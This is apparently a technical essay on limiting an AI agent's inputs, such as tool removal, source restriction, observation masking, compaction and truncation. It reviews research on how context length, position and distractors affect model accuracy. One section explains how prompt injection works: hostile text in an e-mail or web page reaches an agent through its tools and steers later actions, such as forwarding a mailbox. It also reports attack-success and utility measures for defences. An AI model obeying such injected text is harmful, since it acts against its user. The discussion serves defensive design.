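# Limiting an AI agent's inputs for reliability and security

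## What an agent reads and how it can be limited

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step until it has finished a task. The tools might search a mailbox, open a web page or run a command. Everything the model learns about the task reaches it as text, and the text it has at a given step is its context. Developers measure context in tokens, the units of text a model processes, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The amount of text a model can take in at one time is limited, and developers call this limit its context window.

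Agents act on this text, so irrelevant material may lead them into mistakes, and some of the material may come from people who want an agent to do something its user never asked for. One response to both problems is to give the agent less to read, or the same material in a narrower form. Many developers already do this to save money, but it may not also make agents more accurate or harder to manipulate.

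### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent. The program first assembles a prompt in which the user's request comes after a list of tools with descriptions, rules on which folders and networks the agent may touch, any standing instructions, and the current working directory. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and Codex resends the whole record with every query.

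Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, give the loop a compact notation, which needs only small changes here. Turn $i$ consists of some reasoning $r_i$, an action $a_i$ (usually a tool call) and an observation $o_i$, which is whatever the tool or the environment returns. With $s$ for the system's instructions and tool list and $u$ for the user's request, the history after $t$ turns is

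$$h_t = (s,\ u,\ (r_1,a_1,o_1),\ \dots,\ (r_t,a_t,o_t)).$$

The model produces $r_{t+1}$ and $a_{t+1}$ from this history. An input limit is a function $R$ that stands between the two, so that the model works from

$$c_t = R(h_t)$$

and never sees $h_t$ itself. Su, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ReFold*, build their system in exactly this way: the program keeps the full history and the model receives a reduced rendering of it. With no limit in place, $R$ returns the history unchanged. A simple limit keeps all the reasoning and actions but replaces every observation except the last $M$ with a short placeholder, a technique known as observation masking.

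Without a limit, the model rereads every earlier turn at each step, so the total text it reads grows with the square of the number of steps. If a turn averages 1,000 tokens, a task of 100 turns leaves a history of 100,000 tokens, but the model reads almost five million along the way. Most of this text is tool output, which made up about 84% of an average turn in a preliminary test that Lindenbauer and colleagues ran on a programming agent. Bolin points out that a provider can reuse earlier computation as long as the beginning of the prompt stays identical, so the computation needed to run the model grows only linearly. A limit that rewrites early parts of the history loses some of that saving.

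### Four kinds of limit

Suppose an e-mail assistant can search and read a user's mailbox, open links, and send or delete messages. The user asks it to find the plumber's latest invoice and report the amount due.

The operator can restrict which sources the assistant reaches. For example, the assistant might search only messages from people in the user's address book, and open no links. A stranger's message then never becomes an observation. Similarly, the Codex tool list that Bolin prints includes a web search tool with external web access switched off.

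The operator can also limit which tools the assistant has. Reporting an amount doesn't require sending or deleting messages, so the operator can remove those tools for this task. This shortens the prompt a little, because the prompt includes each tool's name, description and parameters. More importantly, it limits what the assistant can do after reading a message. An instruction to forward the whole mailbox would still reach the model, but the model would have no tool for forwarding.

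The operator can also control how much of a result the assistant sees, and in what form. Su and colleagues cut every command output at 10,000 characters in their experiments. For e-mail, a program could remove signatures and quoted replies, or extract the amount due and pass on only that number. A number alone leaves almost no room for distraction or hidden instructions, but it can also omit details the assistant needs, such as a deposit the user has already paid.

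Finally, the program can limit how long a result stays in the context. Once the assistant has noted the amount, the program can replace the invoice with a placeholder. It can also replace a stretch of history with a summary written by a model. Developers call this compaction, and Codex does it automatically when a conversation passes a set length. By then the assistant has read the full invoice at least once, and deleting it later can't undo a mistake the assistant made at that step.

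These limits act on different parts of $h_t$. Removing a tool changes $s$, trimming a result changes the newest $o_i$, and masking changes the old ones. Restricting sources determines which observations can occur at all. Su and colleagues let the agent ask for any removed item back, which is possible because the program still holds the full history. But if a source restriction kept the assistant from opening a message, the program can't restore it, because the message was never in the history.

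### Two claims, and how to measure them

The reliability argument for limiting inputs is that agents make fewer mistakes when they have less to read. *LongSeeker* (2026), a paper on search agents, says that irrelevant observations pile up and lower the signal-to-noise ratio of the history. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) says more cautiously that a model's reasoning and its ability to follow instructions "may drop" as the context expands. Both papers give a reason to limit inputs, but experiments are needed to determine how large the effect is and whether a given limit removes it.

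The security argument for limiting an agent's inputs is that it gives attackers fewer ways to influence the agent. The main concern is prompt injection, which is text written by someone other than the user or operator to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual route. An attacker who controls neither the user's request nor the program writes an e-mail, a web page or an entry in a shared document. The agent fetches it with an ordinary tool, the text stays in the context, and it may influence an action several steps later. If the agent then proposes to send a message, the action alone does not reveal whether the proposal came from the user's request or the attacker's text.

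In the setting studied in *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026), observations are the only part of the context that comes from outside the trust boundary, which makes them the natural place for a defensive limit. The paper adds that legitimate tool output often contains instructions too, such as a request to enter a code sent to the user's inbox, so an agent that ignored every instruction in its observations would fail at ordinary work.

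A limit may improve reliability without improving security, or the reverse. Masking the invoice after ten turns shortens the context, but the agent has already had ten turns in which to follow an injected sentence. A 10,000-character limit also leaves room for a one-line injection. Removing the sending tool blocks an attack but leaves the agent with nearly as much to read.

Two measures run through the research. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that an agent completes. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Dhouib and colleagues define both by checks on the final state of the environment. Write $G_u = 1$ if the user's request was in fact fulfilled and $G_{adv} = 1$ if the attacker's goal was. Then:

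- utility without attack is the share of clean runs with $G_u = 1$;
- utility under attack is the share of runs containing an injection with $G_u = 1$;
- attack success rate is the share of runs containing an injection with $G_{adv} = 1$.

Both checks can succeed in a single run, as when the assistant reports the right amount and also forwards the mailbox.

Attack success rate is hard to interpret without utility, because an agent that stops calling tools resists nearly every attack but completes almost no tasks. Dhouib and colleagues tested their defence, which trains the model rather than limiting its input, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the output of an agent's tools. The defence cut the attack success rate of a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered its utility without attack by one percentage point. Another training method, SecAlign++, was equally robust but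 lowered utility by seven points.

The measured success rate also depends on which attacks are used and how success is defined. Dhouib and colleagues use static attacks, which are worded without regard to the defence. Adaptive attacks, which are designed or revised with knowledge of the defence, are a harder test. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the unauthorised action is carried out, and record separately whether the agent proposed it. Two studies can therefore report different rates for much the same behaviour.

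### Why less information should not help

Standard decision theory gives a reason to doubt both claims. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" that an ideal reasoner never expects to lose by looking at free information. He was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the argument and traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage.

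Suppose the reasoner is unsure which of several hypotheses $H_i$ is true, and let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of act $j$ if $H_i$ holds. A free observation has possible outcomes $E_k$. Good's proof comes down to the inequality

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

On the left, the reasoner looks first and then picks the best act for each outcome, while on the right it picks one act for all outcomes. A reasoner that looks first can still choose the same act whatever it sees, so looking cannot make the expected result worse.

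Suppose the e-mail assistant must decide whether to pay an invoice that has a 60% chance of being genuine. Paying a genuine invoice is worth 100 to the user, paying a forged one is worth −100, and not paying is worth 0. The assistant can first compare the account number with the one on an older invoice. The account numbers match for 90% of genuine invoices and 20% of forged ones.

| What the assistant knows | Chance: genuine | Chance: forged | Contribution if it pays | Better act |
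|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.60 | 0.40 | +20 | Pay |
| Numbers match | 0.54 | 0.08 | +46 | Pay |
| Numbers differ | 0.06 | 0.32 | −26 | Do not pay |

If the assistant doesn't check whether the numbers match, it pays the invoice, for an expected payoff of 20. If it checks, it pays only when they match, and the expected payoff rises to 46. Useless information doesn't harm an ideal reasoner, because if the numbers matched equally often for genuine and forged invoices, the assistant would pay whether or not they matched, and the expected payoff would still be 20.

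The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Ahmed and Salow stress in *Don't Look Now* that "free" means looking takes no time and forgoes no opportunity, as well as costing no money, and that looking must not affect the events on which success depends. The reasoner must also update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. (Ahmed and Salow also argue that the theorem can fail even for a careful reasoner if its observations are inexact, such as a glance at an unmarked clock.) An input limit can help where one of these conditions fails.

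Real agents may use information badly. Suppose that after comparing the invoices the assistant picks the worse act with probability $q$. Its expected result is then $46 - 72q$, which falls below 20 only when $q$ exceeds about 36%, so relevant information can help even an agent that often misuses it. If the old invoice is irrelevant and reading it causes the same kind of error, the expected result is $20(1-q)$, and any chance of error lowers it. By this calculation, a limit that removes irrelevant text is much more likely to help than one that cuts indiscriminately.

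Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, treat the general case. They study someone who chooses which data to collect while a fixed rule, possibly a frozen model, acts on the data. A developer who decides what an agent reads is in much the same position. The expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss of an ideal reasoner with the same data} + \text{extra loss because the fixed rule acts instead}.$$

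Discarding information can never reduce the first part, so a limit is worth having when it reduces the second part by more than it raises the first. For rules that depend only on the probabilities the data support, Iqbal and Rainforth prove that more information never hurts if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of those probabilities. This means that the average loss over the beliefs new evidence might produce must never exceed the loss from keeping the original belief. Where that fails, preferring less data is rational. Their result covers a single final decision, but an agent makes many, and each affects what it reads next.

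Reading may also carry a penalty. In *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026) describe the trade-off for a robot's memory as choosing the set $M$ of stored items that maximises the value of the information minus $C|M|$, where $C$ is the penalty for recalling one item. Estimating that value is the difficult part, and they have not yet implemented their method for doing so.

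Reading a record can itself limit what an agent is able to do. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) tested agents in small fictional worlds where they could read records and then travel back in time to change one event, or two in a few worlds. Whatever an agent had read became fixed. In one world, looking at a photograph first cut the chance of success from 100% to 30%. Across 30 worlds where the best policy was to leave a certain record unread, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read it in 56% of runs and succeeded in 67%, against 91% for the best policy. When reading provided information without fixing events, the same model matched the best policy. A short warning under every record reduced the harmful reads to 1%. Time travel is a contrived setting, but e-mail read receipts have a similar structure, since opening the message notifies the sender. Zhang's results suggest that current agents can recognise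 a harmful read but often fail to do so unprompted, which gives some support to limits or reminders from outside the model.

The remaining case is an adversary who chooses what the agent reads. Suppose forgers learn to copy the plumber's account number, so that every forged invoice matches. An ideal reasoner who knows this ignores the comparison and pays either way, and its expected payoff is still 20. An assistant that still trusts the comparison pays only on a match, and its expected payoff is 14, less than if it had not looked. The loss comes from a mistaken belief about who produced the text, so a better reasoner could avoid it without any limit on what it reads.

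That defence is not always available, because attackers also respond to what the agent does. Information that cannot hurt one person deciding alone can hurt when several parties interact. Zhang cites Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 finding that traders can be worse off if someone announces an outcome before they trade. If forgers send invoices because they know the assistant opens mail from strangers, a rule against opening such mail may reduce the number of forgeries sent as well as the number read.

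## How length, position and irrelevant text affect accuracy

A longer context can make a model less accurate in at least three ways, and each needs a different fix. The fact the model needs may be in a part of the context that it uses poorly. A program can then move or repeat the important text without removing anything. Other text may lead the model to a wrong answer, in which case the program has to find and remove that text. Extra length may also reduce accuracy by itself, even if the added text is blank. The program can then remove anything the task doesn't need, however harmless it looks.

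Researchers have mostly separated the effects of length, position and irrelevant text by asking a model one question at a time, rather than following agents through long sessions. With single questions, they can change one factor and hold the rest fixed. In an agent's context, all three usually change at once.

### Position

The best-known result on position comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question together with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were the passages that a search system rated closest to the question among those that did not answer it. For 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, the researchers changed only the position of the answering passage in the list.

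Accuracy was highest when the passage containing the answer came first or last, and fell when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the right passage, and 56.1% from memory, with no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it scored below 56.1%, so it would have done better with no passages at all. Good's theorem rules this out for an ideal reasoner. Versions of the same models with larger context windows were no more accurate on inputs that fit in both windows.

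The U shape does not appear in every test. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models mostly favoured the text nearest the end. On long inputs, they often used a fact in the middle more easily than one at the start. *Context Rot* (2025), a report by the retrieval software company Chroma, placed a single fact at 11 positions in a long document and found no notable difference between them.

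However, finding a fact is easier than reasoning from it. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) tested models on a school mathematics problem placed in the middle or at the end of a long text. The rest of the text was similar problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, or unrelated news and encyclopedia prose. All nine models came from Chinese companies, and four were newer releases from companies already represented among the other five. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle.

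| Company | Model | Solved problems as filler, 64,000 tokens | Unsolved problems as filler, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −76 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | −32 | −56 |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −26 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.1 (newer) | +2 | −36 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | −4 | −32 |
| Moonshot | Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −54 |
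| Moonshot | Kimi-K2.6 (newer) | +2 | −20 |

With solved problems as filler, three of the four newer models had little or no gap left, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro had a smaller one than its predecessor. With unsolved problems, all four still lost 16 to 56 points, depending on the model and the length, and GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost more than the older models from the same companies. Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so a ten-point difference between two models means little, but the larger drops are well outside the noise. Unrelated prose did much less harm. In the five older models it made almost no difference at 8,000 tokens, and at 64,000 tokens only a small Qwen model had a clear drop (30 points).

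If position alone caused the errors, the filler's topic shouldn't matter so much. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the correct answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% at the end. It seems the models were often solving the wrong problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that what they call "positional sensitivity" may partly be interference from similar text, and that their data can't fully separate the two.

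They also tried adding a second copy of the problem at the end. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models within four points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. At 64,000 tokens, it did so for two of the four older models that needed it, while the other two stayed 10 and 12 points short. The researchers call this a diagnostic and caution against treating it as a fix, because a second copy also adds repetition and emphasis. Still, the result suggests that developers could test restating the user's request near the end of an agent's history. The request normally appears near the start, so restating it would put it where these models used it best and add only a few tokens.

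### Irrelevant text

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much she spends on soap in a year. The answer is $48. The added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. A model that had solved the original problem answered $96 after this addition, because it multiplied $8 by 12. With a different style of prompt, it assumed the soap lasted ten months, made another mistake and answered $960.

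The test used 100 problems that at least one of the prompting methods could solve in their original form. When prompted to reason step by step, code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95% of the originals and 72.4% of the versions with an added sentence. It solved only 6% of the problems regardless of which tested sentence was added. An agent that works correctly on a clean input may therefore fail when one line is added, and an average score can hide how often this happens.

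Added sentences that resembled the problem reduced accuracy the most. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was not. It was also lower when the sentence mentioned people related to the characters than when it mentioned strangers (68.3% against 76.6%). The size of the number in the sentence had less effect.

Two methods recovered some of the lost accuracy without removing the irrelevant text. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Sampling 20 solutions and taking the most common answer raised it to 88.1%, although even then the model solved every variant of only 30% of the problems.

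Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have the same weakness. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built a more controlled version of the test and found that irrelevant text still affected both the steps a model chose and its arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors made models more robust, including on problems unlike those in training.

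Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. It separated irrelevant content, which has nothing to do with the question, from distractors, which in the report's narrower sense are on the right topic but don't answer the question. Earlier work had mixed the two. One question asked for the best writing advice the speaker had received from a college classmate, and the right answer was to write every week. One distractor was the best writing tip from a college professor, which was to write every day.

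One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and these drops were larger when the surrounding text was longer. Claude models often responded that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. This difference matters for agents because an agent can search again if it finds no answer, but will act on a wrong answer it accepts as correct.

Chroma also compared models' accuracy on chat records averaging about 113,000 tokens with their accuracy on extracts of about 300 tokens that contained only what the question required. Every model did better on the extracts. This is the report's most practical result, because people designing an agent's memory face a similar choice. But the test doesn't separate the effects of length, distractors and having to search, because the extracts removed all three. Chroma has a commercial interest in concluding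 that developers should retrieve less text, though the report's code is public.

It isn't always obvious which text will reduce accuracy. In the same report, all 18 models found a fact more easily in a document whose sentences were in random order than in one that read normally. Someone editing an agent's context by eye would probably have expected the opposite.

Text that doesn't contain the answer can also help. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives the example of completing the phrase "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Given only that phrase, Llama-3.1-8B favored words such as "love" and "football". When the phrase followed a sentence saying that the primary language in Russia is Russian, the model favored "Spanish". The added sentence says nothing about Argentina, but it shows that the answer should be the name of a language. By contrast, unrelated or random text slightly lowered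 the right answer's score in all but one of the models tested.

This evidence therefore supports limiting inputs selectively, by removing text that resembles the needed information and could be mistaken for it, such as an old version of an invoice or the description of a tool that does nearly the right thing. A simple filter is most likely to miss this text because it measures relevance by resemblance.

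### Length alone

In all of these experiments, a longer text also gave the model more to search through and more distractions. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove both effects. They split each problem into its evidence and its question and put filler between the two. The problems covered school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, short programming tasks, and a deliberately trivial exercise, adding three numbers from a list of 50.

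The researchers first checked whether the models could still find the evidence by asking them separately to recite it word for word. When essays were used as filler to bring the input to about 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without error, as well as it did with the short versions. Its accuracy in answering them still fell by 24.2%. Failure to find the text couldn't explain the drop, but the essays might still have distracted the model.

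The next version of the experiment replaced the essays with whitespace. At 30,000 tokens, accuracy fell by at least 7 points on every task for both small open models in the study, Llama and Mistral. Llama lost 48 points on adding three numbers, and Mistral lost 30 on school mathematics. To test whether the distance between evidence and question caused these losses, the researchers moved the whitespace to the front, leaving the evidence right beside the question. The losses were smaller but still reached 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

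Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not use those tokens. The words it could use were the same as in the short version, but 30,000 positions separated the evidence from the question. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, 30,000 masked | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, 30,000 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
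| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Distracting words can't have caused these drops, because the model had none to read. Together with the recitation test, the drops are strong evidence that some models lose accuracy on long inputs for reasons other than distraction or trouble finding the relevant text.

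The phrase "length alone" slightly overstates what the experiments establish, because no single test removed both the added distance and the distracting filler. In the masked test, the distance between evidence and question still grew. In the test with the evidence beside the question, the distance stayed fixed, but the model could still attend to thousands of spaces. On programming, Llama also lost more accuracy with masked filler than with whitespace (50 points against 19.4), which is odd if masking is the milder condition. The model may have rarely or never seen large, empty gaps in position during training.

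The effects on larger commercial models were much smaller. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and none on adding numbers, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. The paper prints identical rows for Claude on two different tasks, so its Claude figures are best set aside. The large effects come from two small models, and applying them to a frontier model of 2026 without a new test would be a mistake.

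Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant evidence, then solves the problem in a new prompt that contains the recitation but not the long text. On school mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of essays added, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Some of the gain isn't due to length, since the procedure also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without the essays. GPT-4o improved by at most four points on questions about sets of documents. The method also depends on an accurate recitation, because the model can't recover a needed fact in the second step if it left that fact out in the first.

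### Long contexts in 2026

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent measurements. It covers 26 models at eight input lengths, doubling from 8,000 tokens to about a million. It tests seven abilities at these lengths, including finding specific passages, combining scattered facts, answering questions from documents, learning from examples and understanding code. An eighth part uses realistic documents at their original lengths.

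For each ability, the score up to a length $L$ is the average height of the accuracy curve. With $s(\ell_i)$ for the score at length $\ell_i$, and $\ell_n = L$,

$$\text{score}(L) = \frac{1}{\ell_n-\ell_0}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(\ell_{i+1}-\ell_i)\,\frac{s(\ell_i)+s(\ell_{i+1})}{2}.$$

Each test length is double the previous one, so the range from half a million to a million tokens makes up about half of the million-token score. The overall score is the harmonic mean of three category scores, which pulls it toward a model's weakest category. The realistic-documents category is the same at both reporting lengths, so the overall scores understate how much the other abilities decline.

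On average, the overall score up to a million tokens was 24.3% lower than the score up to 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6 declined least, from 77.1 to 70.5, and GPT-5.5 went from 74.6 to 67.8. GPT-5.2 scored nearly the same as GPT-5.5 up to 128,000 tokens but fell to 58.2, so a developer who compared the two only on moderately long inputs would have missed the difference on very long ones. GLM-4.7, run without its reasoning mode, declined most, from 39.9 to 15.8.

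Up to 128,000 tokens, most models' scores fell gradually, by a roughly constant amount each time the length doubled. Beyond that point, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash continued to decline slowly, losing between 5 and 15 points by a million tokens. Others dropped suddenly: Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 66.4 at 128,000 tokens to 54.4 at 256,000, and GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 to 7.0.

Some of these sudden drops are poor evidence of how well a model uses long text, because the test program cut out the middle of any input longer than the model's context window and asked the question anyway. The model may have failed because the answer had been removed. A gradual decline suggests that shortening the context will bring steady, modest gains, whereas a sudden drop at the edge of the window requires a hard cap on length or a better choice of what to cut.

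The decline also depended on the task. GPT-5.2's score for finding passages fell from 88.2 at the shorter reporting length to 47.3 at the longer one, where its score for learning from examples was still 98.0. Code understanding declined comparatively little in most models. An agent that searches a long record for particular facts therefore has more to gain from a shorter context than one that follows a long list of examples.

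*ATLAS* measures how well models perform on long inputs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length. In one of its tasks, a model traces connections through a graph, and longer inputs contain larger graphs. Chroma had already pointed out that this makes the problem harder as well as longer. The newest models in *ATLAS* are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Companies have released stronger models since the paper appeared in May 2026, and performance can change a lot between versions, as the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 shows.

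### Proposed causes

Some proposed explanations concern attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other tokens as it processes each one. In most language models, a token can draw only on the tokens before it. If the question comes last, the model processes every document without access to the question. Liu and colleagues tested this by putting the question both before and after the text. In a task of looking up one of 300 random codes, the worst-case accuracy of one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 45.6% to 100%. The same change made little difference in the test with Wikipedia passages.

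They also tested models that read their input in both directions. The accuracy of one of these, Flan-UL2, varied by only 1.9 points with the position of the relevant information, on inputs no longer than those it was trained on. On longer inputs, it also did worse when that information was in the middle. One-way attention therefore explains some retrieval failures, but models without it can also miss information in the middle of their input.

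Liu and colleagues compared a model before and after it was trained to follow instructions. Both versions showed the U shape, and the gap between the best and worst positions was smaller after the training. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that such training teaches a model to favour the start of its input because the instruction often comes first in the training examples.

The better-supported explanation is that models get too little practice in using information from every part of a long text. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes an attempt to provide that practice by training Mistral-7B on artificial texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, with questions whose answers lay in short segments of about 128 tokens. The trained model largely overcame the weakness in using information from the middle of a text. This is good evidence that training can fix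 the problem, although the fix could work even if too little practice wasn't the original cause.

Du and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the effect of length, that training biases models toward certain positions. Their masked test fits this explanation because it changed only the position of the question relative to the evidence. However, they did not retrain a model to check, and the explanation is harder to reconcile with the losses that remained when the evidence was right beside the question.

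The most direct evidence about distraction comes from the models' errors. The models in the 2023 arithmetic tests often used the number from the added sentence, and the models tested by Zhang and colleagues often gave the answer to a neighbouring problem. These errors show that the models used irrelevant text, but not why they failed to distinguish it from the relevant text. Chroma says it cannot explain the decline it measured or the advantage of shuffled text.

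It's also unclear why the newer models improved. Three of the four newer models in the position study use sparse attention, in which each token draws on only a selected part of the context, while several of the older ones use full attention. Their training will have differed too, and people outside the companies can't easily separate its effect from that of the attention method.

### Cutting the text without cutting the answer

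A model that uses the middle of its context poorly, as described in *Lost in the Middle*, may still be using it. A program that shortens the context by cutting the middle, as the one in *ATLAS* did, may therefore remove text the model would have used. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) measured how much the choice of what to cut matters by shortening the same test inputs to 75%, 50% and 25% of their length in two ways. The first kept the beginning and end and dropped the middle, so an input cut to a quarter consisted of its first and last eighths. The second identified the text needed for the answer and cut only from the rest.

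One of the tests, BABILong, hides short statements about people, objects and rooms in text from old books and asks questions about them. Because the statements use a small fixed vocabulary, a program can find all of them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the full text and with a quarter of it.

| Model | Middle removed: full text → quarter | Only distractors removed: full text → quarter |
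|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6 → 5.8 | 19.6 → 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 → 15.8 | 32.5 → 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7 → 28.3 | 72.5 → 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1 → 30.8 | 93.3 → 95.0 |

Removing the middle greatly reduced every model's accuracy, and the strongest models lost the most because they had the most correct answers to lose. Accuracy fell because only 0.8% of the inputs still contained all the statements after the cut to a quarter. In terms of the two-part loss that Iqbal and Rainforth describe, this cut raised the part that even an ideal reasoner would incur. The other cut did not change that part and could only affect how well the model used the input it had.

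Removing only distractors clearly improved the accuracy of the two weaker models and did not significantly change that of the two stronger ones. These averages probably understate the benefit for inputs with a lot of filler, because a quarter of the BABILong inputs had none. On the graph task, removing only distractors changed the four models' scores by between −4 and +8 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. For strong models on inputs like these, the main reason to remove distractors is that it saves money without lowering accuracy.

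The careful cut also had an advantage that no working agent has, because its designer knew how each test was built and could check the selected text against the known answer. Arjmandi treats the results as an upper limit on what a retrieval system could achieve. A real filter has to select text based on a prediction of what the task needs, often before that is clear. An earlier result gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost when a filter selects too little. When Liu and colleagues gave models 50 search results instead of 20, accuracy rose by only 1 to 1.5 points, so most of the extra passages were of no use. But the rise means that the models could answer a few questions only with text from the lower part of the list.

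Some tasks have no distractors to remove. If an agent has to report which category appears most often in a list, deleting any entry can change the answer. In other tasks, the needed text is hard to define even with full knowledge of the test. One of Arjmandi's tests asked models to reproduce a particular reply from a long conversation that contained several identical requests. The careful cut kept every copy of the request with its reply, along with the opening and the final question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still lost 11 points, a significant drop that Arjmandi attributes to context in the deleted turns that the definition of needed text did not cover.

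## Removing old tool output during long tasks

A program running an agent can rarely determine which text the task still needs, so many programs go by age instead. A file listing from forty turns ago probably matters less than an error message that has just arrived. Observation masking and compaction both select text by age, but compaction also replaces the agent's own reasoning.

A growing share of model use involves this choice. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, reports in *State of AI 2026* (2026) that agents sent 79% of the tokens passing through its service by November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025.

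### Observation masking

Masking takes place just before each call to the model. The program leaves the last $M$ turns alone and swaps each earlier observation $o_i$ for a placeholder $p_i$, such as a note giving the number of lines removed. After $t$ turns, the model sees $o_i'$ in place of $o_i$, where

$$o_i' = \begin{cases} o_i & \text{if } i > t-M,\\ p_i & \text{if } i \le t-M. \end{cases}$$

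The system's instructions and the user's request don't change.

Suppose a shop program reads the price "1.200,50" as 1.2, and a user asks a coding agent to fix the bug without editing the tests. The table shows the session after five turns, with a window of $M=2$.

| Turn | Action | Observation before masking | Observation after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the files | 40 file names (300 tokens) | Placeholder |
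| 2 | Open prices.py | The whole file (6,000 tokens) | Placeholder |
| 3 | Run the tests | Log with a failure at line 88 of prices.py (2,500 tokens) | Placeholder |
| 4 | Edit line 88 | The changed lines (200 tokens) | Unchanged |
| 5 | Run the tests | Log with a new failure at line 140 (2,500 tokens) | Unchanged |

Masking cuts the observations from 11,500 tokens to 2,700, plus three short placeholders. The agent can still see that it opened prices.py, ran the tests and blamed line 88, because its own reasoning and actions remain. But it now needs to look at line 140, and its only copy of that line was in turn 2, so it has to use another turn to reopen the file. The new copy will include the edit to line 88, which the old copy did not.

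Masking slows the growth of the context but doesn't stop it. If a turn averages 1,000 tokens and 84% of that is tool output, the context holds about 48,000 tokens after 250 turns with $M=10$, instead of 250,000. Some programs use a milder version, such as a coding program described by indepth.dev that keeps recent tool results intact and shortens older ones.

### Compaction

The version of compaction that Lindenbauer and colleagues tested has two settings: $N$, the number of turns to summarise at once, and $M$, the number of recent turns to keep whole. When $N+M$ turns have built up since the last summary, the program sends the oldest $N$ of them to the summarising model, together with the previous summary. Writing $T_i$ for turn $i$ and $S$ for the new summary, the agent then works from

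$$c_t = (s,\ u,\ S,\ T_{t-M+1},\ \dots,\ T_t).$$

With $N=21$ and $M=10$, the first summary comes after turn 31 and covers turns 1 to 21. The next comes after turn 52 and covers the first summary and turns 22 to 42. However long the session runs, the context holds at most about 30 full turns plus the summary.

The researchers prompt the summariser to record the user's requirements, finished and pending work, the state of the code, failing tests and changes made. In the shop example, turns 1 to 3 might become: "User wants prices such as 1.200,50 read correctly, tests unchanged. Failure traced to line 88 of prices.py." This summary uses a few dozen tokens, compared with 8,800 for the three observations.

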